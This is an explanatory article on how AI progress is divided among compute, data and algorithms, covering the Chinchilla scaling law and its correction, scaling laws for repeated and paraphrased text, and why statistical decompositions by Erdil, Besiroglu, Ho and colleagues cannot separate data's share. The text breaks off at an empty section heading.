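# Why the contribution of data to AI progress is hard to isolate

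## What does it mean to divide AI progress among compute, data and algorithms?

Researchers usually trace progress in artificial intelligence to three inputs: the computing power used to train a system (compute), the data it is trained on, and the algorithms that govern the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, gives a rate for each. Compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, training datasets grow about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves somewhere between twofold and sixfold. These rates cannot be combined into a total because they measure different kinds of things. The compute and data rates measure inputs, but the efficiency rate measures a result, namely how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. Nobody can tell from such figures how much of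 the improvement came from data, and the usual estimates don't address the question, since they divide progress only into compute and everything else.

### Tokens, loss and benchmark scores

The argument mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that turns an input text into a prediction. Developers collect a body of text, the corpus, and cut it into tokens, each a word or part of one. In pre-training, the network processes the corpus and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. An optimization procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people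 prefer or that a program verifies.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters and a corpus of 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Pre-training lowers a model's loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens.

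A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Most people care more about scores than losses because they want a model to answer questions or do tasks, and a loss measures how well it predicts the next word of a text.

Pre-training loss predicts test scores only loosely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on pre-training loss and test performance, and found that a linear trend fitted closely in just 39% of cases. The relation depends partly on the training corpus. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots of models saved during training). Models with the same corpus and a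 similar training loss did about equally well on the test tasks, even if one was a transformer (the standard design) and the other a Mamba, a network with a quite different design. Changing the corpus shifted the whole relation. They measured the loss on the correct answers rather than the percentage right, so their result is probably tidier than one about scores would be.

If benchmark questions are in the training data, the score rises, but the ability it is meant to measure may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this contamination as one reason for the gap between test results and usefulness in real settings.

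### Why losses on two corpora do not compare

A model's loss can only be interpreted relative to the text it was computed on. If a corpus consists of one sentence repeated a million times, even a small model will soon reach a loss close to zero, and it will be useless. Real corpora also differ in how predictable they are, though by less. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, compressed samples of computer code and ordinary prose with gzip, a common file-compression program. The code shrank further because it is more regular, which also makes it easier to predict. A developer who added a great deal of code to a corpus could therefore see the training loss fall without having made a better model.

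The formulas that researchers fit to losses include a constant for this, called the irreducible loss. It is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and an unlimited corpus, because text is never completely predictable. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora that ranged from web pages to pure code, and had to fit a separate irreducible loss for each corpus. A loss of, say, 2.0 could therefore be close to the irreducible loss for one corpus and well above it for another. Pandey also fitted a formula to each of several small artificial languages and got a different law every time, though the details of those fits deserve little weight, because one put the irreducible loss below minus 1,600 and a loss cannot be negative.

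The obvious remedy is to test every model on the same text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) does this with more than 200 evaluations on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-standing collections of English text. Even then, the per-token average can mislead, because two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, therefore also computes perplexity per character and per word.

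A shared test text also favors whichever corpus resembles it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used code to test models trained on web pages that contained little of it. The projected loss levelled off well above what training directly on code would reach, however large the model. How good a corpus looks therefore depends on the test, whether the measure is loss or a benchmark score.

### The curve and the shift

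Capability, as measured by some benchmark, rises with training compute when plotted on a graph where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated this curve with round numbers in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

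An improvement shifts this curve to the left. In Amodei's example, the 40% score that cost $10 million now costs $5 million, which he calls a 2x compute multiplier. Because his axis is in dollars, new generations of chips also shift the curve. If the axis were in FLOP, only better methods or better data could shift it.

The compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that number. Suppose the old method scores 40% with 10^24 FLOP and the new one reaches the same score with half as much, so the multiplier is 2. If the developer then spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the new method, effective compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model scores what the old method would have scored with that much compute. On a curve as steep as Amodei's, where each tenfold increase in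 compute adds 20 points, that is about 56%. Of the gain of nearly 16 points, about nine and a half come from the extra compute and six from the better method.

The gap between the two curves can be measured horizontally, as the compute saved at equal capability, or vertically, as the capability gained at equal compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both directly from released models. Developers mostly use the improvement to gain capability. According to Amodei, companies put the savings straight into training smarter models and end up spending more.

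This arithmetic assumes that the two curves are parallel. A post in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that an improvement may also make the curve steeper. The multiplier then grows with the compute budget, so there is no single figure to report. Effective compute also works less well as a measure when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gets a large multiplier because the usual accounts leave out the compute that went into the larger one. But this gain does not extend to the top of the curve, because a developer cannot use distillation to make a model better than any that already exists.

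### Compute and the remainder

Dividing past progress means doing the same calculation backwards. Nobody observes the multiplier, so investigators infer it. They estimate how much compute an older and a newer model took, compare what the two can do, and work out how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new result. The multiplier is whatever the growth in compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that labor and capital do not explain.

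This remainder, usually called algorithmic progress, includes anything that improved results per FLOP, not only the new architectures and better mathematics that the name suggests. Ho and colleagues, who set out to separate algorithmic improvements from the scaling of models and datasets, mention training on textbook-quality examples and pruning poor data alongside new architectures as ways to make training more efficient, but their method cannot distinguish their effects. The Epoch AI post instead uses *software progress* for all improvement at fixed training compute, whether it comes from the data or from the training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and settings). It describes "algorithmic progress" as probably a misnomer, partly because of researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of it came from better data.

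Changing the corpus alone can produce a sizeable multiplier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study with researchers from Apple, selected web documents that resembled the practice questions of ten benchmarks and compared results across more than 500 trained models. The selected documents gave a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text and 2.1 over a strong existing filtered corpus. These numbers somewhat overstate the method's benefit because the documents were chosen to suit the benchmarks used for scoring, although a version aimed at 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines. Someone who knew only the compute and scores of these models would have attributed the whole 4.7 to algorithmic progress.

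### Three things called "data"

"Data" covers the number of tokens in a corpus, their quality, and whether people supplied them. Each can change while the other two stay the same, and much confusion about data's share of AI progress comes from using evidence about one as if it were evidence about another.

The simplest measure of data is the number of tokens. The 2.5-fold annual growth in training datasets, for example, is growth in token count. Training on more tokens also takes more operations, which raises the question of whether more data is distinct from more compute in scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and token count. Statistical decompositions of past progress also measure data by token count, so the effect of data quality falls into the remainder.

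Data quality is how much a token of a corpus improves a stated test result, compared with a token of some reference corpus. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) include it as a separate term in the formula for loss, alongside the number of tokens. They varied quality by adding noise to their training data, and found that cleaner data allowed a smaller model and less compute. But noise is a narrow measure of quality. A well-edited cookbook is free of noise and still poor preparation for algebra. The study with the Apple researchers gives the example of a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article, which nobody can rank by quality without specifying a task. Quality is also at issue in whether better data is mistaken for a better algorithm, what happens when experimenters swap corpora and recipes separately, and why the answer changes with the size of the model and the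 choice of test.

Human-supplied data are the text, labels, demonstrations and tasks that people made, whether or not they made them for training. Synthetic data are data that a model wrote or rewrote. Experiments that remove human data concern the human-supplied kind, as would any measurement meant to isolate what people contributed. Most of the money that developers pay data suppliers also goes toward human-supplied data.

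The number of tokens in a corpus, their quality and the amount of human writing behind them do not always change together. Filtering raises the quality of a corpus but discards human writing. Using a model to rewrite web pages in the style of a textbook adds tokens and perhaps quality, but the human contribution is still only the original pages.

### What forecasts assume

How progress is divided among compute, data and algorithms matters mainly for forecasts. Extrapolations of software progress assume that its causes will continue, and most tie it only to the passage of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests instead that much of the measured gain comes from growth in compute. It attributes 88% of the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more at larger scale, though it extrapolates a long way up from small experiments.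 If it is right, a pause in compute growth would slow software progress too. If better data produced most of the gain, such a pause would probably slow it less, and progress might continue for as long as developers could find or make better data, such as the better practice environments for reinforcement learning mentioned in the Epoch AI post.

Experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will force developers to change their approach, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the availability of training data after 2030 as unknown. A limited supply of human data would likewise constrain progress only if data had driven it, either because larger runs needed more human text or because the software gains came from better human work. The effect would also depend on how the data had improved. Further gains from paying experts to write new material would need more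 experts, but filtering and rewriting get more out of existing text, so progress built on them could continue for some time after the supply of new writing had levelled off.

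## Why do scaling laws count more data as more compute?

Training on more text takes more compute, because the model has to process every new token. Scaling laws link the two more tightly by giving a particular number of tokens for each compute budget. Developers who follow them increase data and compute together, so comparing the models they release doesn't separate the effect of one from the other.

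### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs. A and B set the size of the two extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.35, for example, ten times as many tokens cut B/D^β to 45% of its previous value. People usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test it.

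At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the cost of training is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were within 10% of 6ND.

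### How to split a compute budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting this into the Chinchilla law leaves only N to choose:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model-size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

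The left side is proportional to the loss that a 1% larger model saves, and the right side to the loss that 1% fewer tokens add. If the left side were larger, the developer could do better by making the model bigger and training it on less text. Solving for both quantities gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) is a constant. The published values are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The best number of parameters then grows as C^0.45 and the best number of tokens as C^0.55, so tenfold compute calls for about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

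Those constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from the colored points in one of the original figures and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.348, β = 0.366, E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085. The original paper had rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, and the original team later confirmed that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early.

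The correction changes the growth rates only a little, to 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens for tenfold compute. It has a larger effect on the recommended number of tokens per parameter, which falls from about 70 to about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their two other methods of finding the best split between parameters and tokens. For the same compute budget, the corrected constants give 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion and 1.4 trillion.

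*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and shows why people can treat 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb. When α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. However, Besiroglu and colleagues mention another team's finding that a lower ratio is best when the data are of higher quality.

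### Why released models cannot separate the two

At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A model with ten times as many parameters trains on ten times as many tokens and uses a hundred times as much compute. The number of tokens therefore grows as the square root of compute.

Now suppose an investigator wants to know how much compute and data each contributed to the scores of many such models, and fits

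score = p log C + q log D + constant

Because D grows as the square root of C, log D is ½ log C plus a constant. The equation reduces to

score = (p + q/2) log C + constant

The scores determine only the sum p + q/2. If that sum is 10, the scores fit equally well whether all the gain came from compute (p = 10, q = 0) or from data (p = 0, q = 20). Statisticians call this collinearity. Collecting more models doesn't help if their developers all followed the same rule. Real developers depart from the rule, which leaves some independent variation, but they often change the corpus or the training recipe at the same time.

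Hoffmann and colleagues could estimate separate terms for model size and tokens because they deliberately trained models with both good and poor splits of compute between the two. Their formula seems to give data a share of the gain from scaling. As compute grows along the best path, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and with the corrected constants the data penalty makes up 49% of the loss above E, so data would account for about half the gain.

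But that half also includes the effect of extra adjustments to the weights, because in a single pass over the corpus, more tokens means more adjustments as well as more distinct text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the data penalty to both the limited number of training steps and the limited sample of text. Their runs always increased steps and text together, so B and β measure their joint effect.

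### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found a very different split, in which the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. The table shows what each estimate implies when compute grows tenfold.

| Estimate | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published constants | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
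| Hoffmann and colleagues, comparing runs of equal compute | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected constants | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through long ones, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

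For about two years, developers put most of their extra compute into parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and MT-NLG had 530 billion. GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on 300 billion tokens, and MT-NLG trained on 270 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes GPT-3 and Gopher as undertrained, at about 1.7 and 1 tokens per parameter. Someone who studied only these models might have concluded that data contributed nothing to progress, because the amount of data had barely changed.

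Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens, using roughly the same compute. It answered 67.6% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and averaged 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, compared with 54.4%. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer and small changes to the tokenizer and training mixture, and because Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs to compare at that scale.

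Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and got a better result, so the usual accounts record the change as an algorithmic gain. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It also predicts that a model with 47 billion parameters could have matched Gopher with half the compute by training on about 890 billion tokens. The better split of compute between parameters and tokens therefore has a compute multiplier of about 2, though most of the difference between Gopher and the smaller model is that the latter would have used three times as much text.

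*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts the move to Chinchilla's split among algorithmic improvements, and Ho and colleagues build their decomposition on an augmented version of the same law. The label is partly fair, because the researchers discovered how to divide a budget, and anyone with enough text could have used their method. Chinchilla drew on the same collection of text as Gopher, and to reach 1.4 trillion tokens the team went through its main set of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. A developer with only 300 billion tokens could not have trained a model this way without a great deal of repetition. The gain depended on both the better method and the larger supply of text, and compute and test scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

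### Small models trained on extra tokens

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers sometimes deliberately train small models on many more tokens than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law. The law gives the model size and token count that minimize loss for a given training budget, but it does not include the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters.

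With the corrected constants, the best use of a tenth of Chinchilla's compute is a model with 22 billion parameters trained on about 440 billion tokens, which reaches a loss of 2.05. A developer could instead use the same compute to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than three times as many. Its loss would be slightly higher, at 2.07, but it would cost about a third as much to run. Growth in dataset size therefore overstates the contribution of data to capability when part of that growth comes from developers wanting models that are cheaper to run.

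### Repeating the same text

Researchers can separate the amount of distinct text from the number of tokens processed by training a model on the same corpus for several passes, or epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did this with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for one epoch on 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size for four epochs on 44 billion. Both runs used the same compute, but the second had a quarter as much distinct text, and its loss was only 0.5% higher.

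They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U + U × R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over 100 billion tokens are then worth about 370 billion fresh tokens, and sixteen passes about 1.05 trillion. No number of repeats can make the corpus worth more than about 1.6 trillion. So for the first few passes, most of the benefit that the Chinchilla law attributes to data comes from processing more tokens, whether or not they are new. After about sixteen passes, further compute on the same text gains very little.

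For 100 million distinct tokens, roughly what filtering leaves for a language such as Basque or Slovenian, the Chinchilla law recommends training a model with about 7 million parameters for a single epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 epochs, which took around 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half. Because the text stayed the same, measuring data by the number of distinct tokens would attribute none of this gain to data.

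*NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public benchmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, turns the same situation into a contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages, with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The organizers contrast it with "speedruns", in which entrants have unlimited data and try to train as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Without a time limit, entrants have more reason to use slow, compute-heavy optimizers and large models with heavy regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its training text).

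A method can therefore be a large improvement in one contest and a waste in the other. The compute multiplier suits the speedrun because it measures how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. In a Slowrun, the comparable number would be how many more tokens the old method would need. Forecasts of what happens when text runs short depend on that second number, but accounts of software progress rarely include it. The Slowrun is a very small test, however, since Chinchilla trained on 14,000 times as many tokens.

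### Separate terms for fresh and derived tokens

In July 2026, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, gave new text and reused text separate terms in the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the number of fresh tokens, each of which the model processes once. D′ is the number of derived tokens, which come from repeating the corpus or having another model paraphrase it. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. Training compute becomes C = 6N(D + D′), so a developer can increase compute without adding new text, and the effects of compute and new text can in principle be measured separately.

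The researchers trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma 3, an open corpus, plus 30 million to 120 billion derived tokens. For the paraphrases, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematics, FAQs or tables. The compute totals exclude this rewriting. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay because the best settings change as repetition increases. The project took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

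First they fitted the ordinary law to runs with a single pass. Then, for each run with derived tokens, they solved for the value of η that would produce the observed loss. The value fell as they added more derived tokens. It also fell with larger models and with more fresh tokens per parameter. They summarized the pattern with two equations, where r = D′/D is the number of derived tokens per fresh token:

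η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)) and R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

R* limits how much repeating a corpus can add. If R* is 4, unlimited repetition adds at most the equivalent of four more corpora of the same size. Muennighoff and colleagues used one R* for every model. Qin and colleagues kept the same curve but let R* vary with model size and tokens per parameter. On runs left out of the fit, the single R* gave prediction errors about 40% larger than the varying one.

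The fitted values are E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. For repetition, ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For paraphrasing, ln K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the repetition ceiling is about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Paraphrasing does better than repetition below about 50 million parameters and worse above about 190 million. Between those sizes, neither is clearly better.

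The fitted law divides training runs into three kinds. A run is compute-bound if more passes over the data or more paraphrases would still lower the loss. It is data-bound once these no longer help and only fresh text would. It is model-bound when the model is so small that even unlimited fresh text would help very little. The compute-bound range shrinks as models grow. Extrapolating to larger models, Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger ones. They expect paraphrasing to be ineffective from about 7 billion parameters when fresh text is plentiful.

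If that is right, extra compute is a poor substitute for new text in the largest models, and the supply of text matters more than the earlier experiments suggested. The evidence is uneven. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, it predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. That error is reasonable for such a large extrapolation, but the differences that matter here can be much smaller, such as the 0.5% difference between four passes and one.

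The estimate of the data exponent β, which determines how much an extra token helps, also depends on which runs are in the fit. With all 356 runs, β is 0.298. Dropping the 15 runs that fitted worst, all of them small models, raises it to about 0.437, and dropping 30 raises it to 0.482. At the lowest value, ten times as many tokens halve the data penalty, while at the highest they cut it by two thirds. Qin and colleagues report that fits whose largest model has at least 60 million parameters recover β to within 0.03 of its full value, but their table lists 0.35 for two of those fits and 0.49 for the third.

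The constants also imply that tenfold compute should be split into about 4 times the parameters and 2.5 times the tokens, roughly halfway between Chinchilla's recommendation and Kaplan's. The difference from Chinchilla may come from the small models, the corpus or the uncertainty in the exponents.

The 8.7-billion-parameter comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues offers a rough check on the extrapolation. For that model size and number of tokens, the constants from Qin and colleagues predict a loss about 2% higher after four passes over a quarter of the text than after one pass over all of it, four times the penalty that the experiment found. The two teams used different corpora and training recipes, so the mismatch doesn't refute the new law, but it suggests that repeated text may keep more of its value in large models than the extrapolation implies. If so, extra compute could make up for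 more of a shortage of fresh text.

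## What did the statistical decompositions measure?

Qin and colleagues could vary compute and fresh text separately because they trained the models themselves. Nobody can repeat the past decade of AI development as a controlled experiment, so the best-known attempts to explain it rely on other people's published models. Investigators collect the models' scores, release dates, sizes and amounts of training data, then fit a scaling law with an added trend that improves predicted performance with each calendar year. The scaling part predicts how much a newer model should gain from being bigger or having more data. Investigators assign any gain beyond that to the yearly trend, which they call algorithmic progress.

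The formulas have a variable for the amount of data but none for its quality, because no one has a measure of quality that covers hundreds of corpora.

An older method uses no fitted formula. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and measured how much less compute later networks needed to match its accuracy. They found a 44-fold reduction, or a halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that such a result depends heavily on the target accuracy. In their own data, the halving time was 7.7 months for a 60% target and 0.7 months for an 88% target, since an early design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a modern score. A fitted formula avoids having to choose a target.

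### Dividing a gain between several causes

A formula that predicts performance doesn't determine how to divide a gain among its causes. Suppose a model scores 20% with an old method and a small amount of compute. Ten times the compute would raise the score to 40%, the new method alone to 25%, and both together to 60%. If the compute changes first, it adds 20 points and the method adds 20. If the method changes first, it adds 5 points and the compute adds 35. Both accounts are correct, and they differ because each change increases the gain from the other.

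The Shapley value, from game theory, is a factor's contribution averaged over every order in which the factors could change. In the example, compute gets (20 + 35)/2 = 27.5 points and the method gets (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, so their shares of the 40-point gain are 69% and 31%. Three factors can change in six orders and four factors in 24. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property together with a few similar ones.

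Investigators who apply Shapley values to historical models need scores for combinations that never existed, such as a 2012 network trained on a 2021 dataset. They take those scores from the fitted formula, so the shares are only as reliable as the formula, and any factor it omits gets no share.

### Counting images

Erdil and Besiroglu assembled over a hundred image classifiers that their developers had tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Leaving out a noise term, they modelled accuracy as

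accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

d = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(images)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, more compute cannot make up for too few images, nor more images for too little compute.

The estimates of a₂ and a₃ were 0.159 and 0.154. The ratio a₂/a₃ is 1.03, so one year of progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^1.03, or 2.8. At that rate, effective compute doubled about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a doubling time of nine months, the average over many resampled versions of their dataset, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

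"Data" in this formula is the number of images in the training set, so cleaner labels or more varied photographs would not change it. Any accuracy they added would show up in the yearly terms or, if the larger datasets were also better, in the coefficient on the number of images.

The data coefficients were also the hardest to estimate. With so few models, the fit produced absurd values for them in about 5% of the resampled datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added regularization, which meant assuming that each coefficient was probably near zero unless the evidence indicated otherwise. They kept this assumption fairly weak, using cross-validation (testing each version of the formula on models left out of the fit) to help decide how weak. But this kind of assumption has the most influence where there is the least evidence, which here was the effect of data.

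In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI rounds the resulting shares to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. Data's share varies considerably between comparisons. AlexNet and ResNet50, a 2015 network, trained on the same number of images, so data's share is zero and algorithms' share is 65%. Data's share is 15% from AlexNet to ViT-e, a much later model, and 21% to 28% in comparisons that start from ResNet50 or the similar ResNeXt-101 and end at the later models. The 10% average includes cases where the dataset did not grow, and it reflects how much datasets grew more than how useful data is.

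The algorithmic share came mostly from improvements that made compute go further. Between AlexNet and ResNet50, these accounted for 60% of the gain, while improvements that made images go further accounted for 5%. But the 95% interval for yearly growth in the effective number of images runs from −47% to +134%, so these models alone don't show whether a given number of images became more useful over time.

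### Counting tokens

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla law and replaced the number of parameters and the number of tokens with effective quantities that grow over time:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is a model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rate g is the yearly growth in parameter efficiency, and h is the yearly growth in data efficiency. If h is 0.7, for example, about half as many tokens have the same effect as a year earlier. The formula omits the irreducible loss E because it could not be estimated reliably from the models, and including it gave almost the same overall rate.

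The fitted values are about 0.06 for g and 0.90 for h. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 per year, and doubles every ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The median doubling time over resampled datasets was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the version Ho and colleagues later published at the NeurIPS conference, the same formula gives 6.1 months, and a pool of alternative formulas gives 7.5, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22.

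Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a rate of this size multiplies effective compute by about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for nearly 60% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain that large, and some improvements help only at certain scales.

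### Where the share for data went

For pairs of well-known models, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to the other into four parts. In the table below, the first two percentage columns show the gains from larger models and larger datasets, and the next two show the gains from using parameters and data more efficiently. The last column is the sum of the first two. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, the main design for language models before the transformer.

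| Comparison | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Both kinds of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN to LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.2% |
| RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% | 81.0% |
| LSTM to Transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 95.0% |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% | 92.7% |

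Ho and colleagues report that compute scaling produced 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms 5% to 40%, but their compute figure includes the data share. Parameter scaling alone accounts for 13% to 79%, which doesn't match the reported range. The sums of the parameter and data shares in the last column do match it, from 59% for the step from RNN to LSTM up to 95% for the step from the transformer to GPT-2.

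Counting dataset growth as compute is reasonable for measuring what a bigger budget bought, but it is a poor choice for measuring the contribution of data. Between the transformer and GPT-3, larger datasets account for 36% of the improvement and better use of data for another 6%, but the headline numbers include the first under compute and the second under algorithms. In the step from RNN to LSTM, most of what the headline numbers count as compute is growth in the dataset.

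The 36% is also a flawed measure of what data contributed. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the training dataset, so further passes over the same text do not count. Many early models in the collection trained only on the small training set that comes with the benchmark. Moving to larger corpora simultaneously changed how much text a model trained on, where the text came from and how many times it was repeated.

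The split between parameter efficiency and data efficiency is even less reliable. Neither yearly trend is statistically significant on its own. Across the resampled datasets, a high estimate for one goes with a low estimate for the other, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. In a robustness check that counted a token each time the model read it, the fitted values imply that parameter efficiency fell by about 40% a year while data efficiency rose more than twentyfold a year. Both figures are hard to believe. The table in the conference version has no column for parameter efficiency, and for the step from RNN to GPT-3 it gives data efficiency a share of 24% instead of 17%, and data scaling a share of 26% instead of 32%.

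Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers, later acknowledged in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates post that most of the measured efficiency gain seemed to come from data, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to parameters instead. Ho calls this weak evidence that better data drove progress, and that seems right.

### Better text or better use of text

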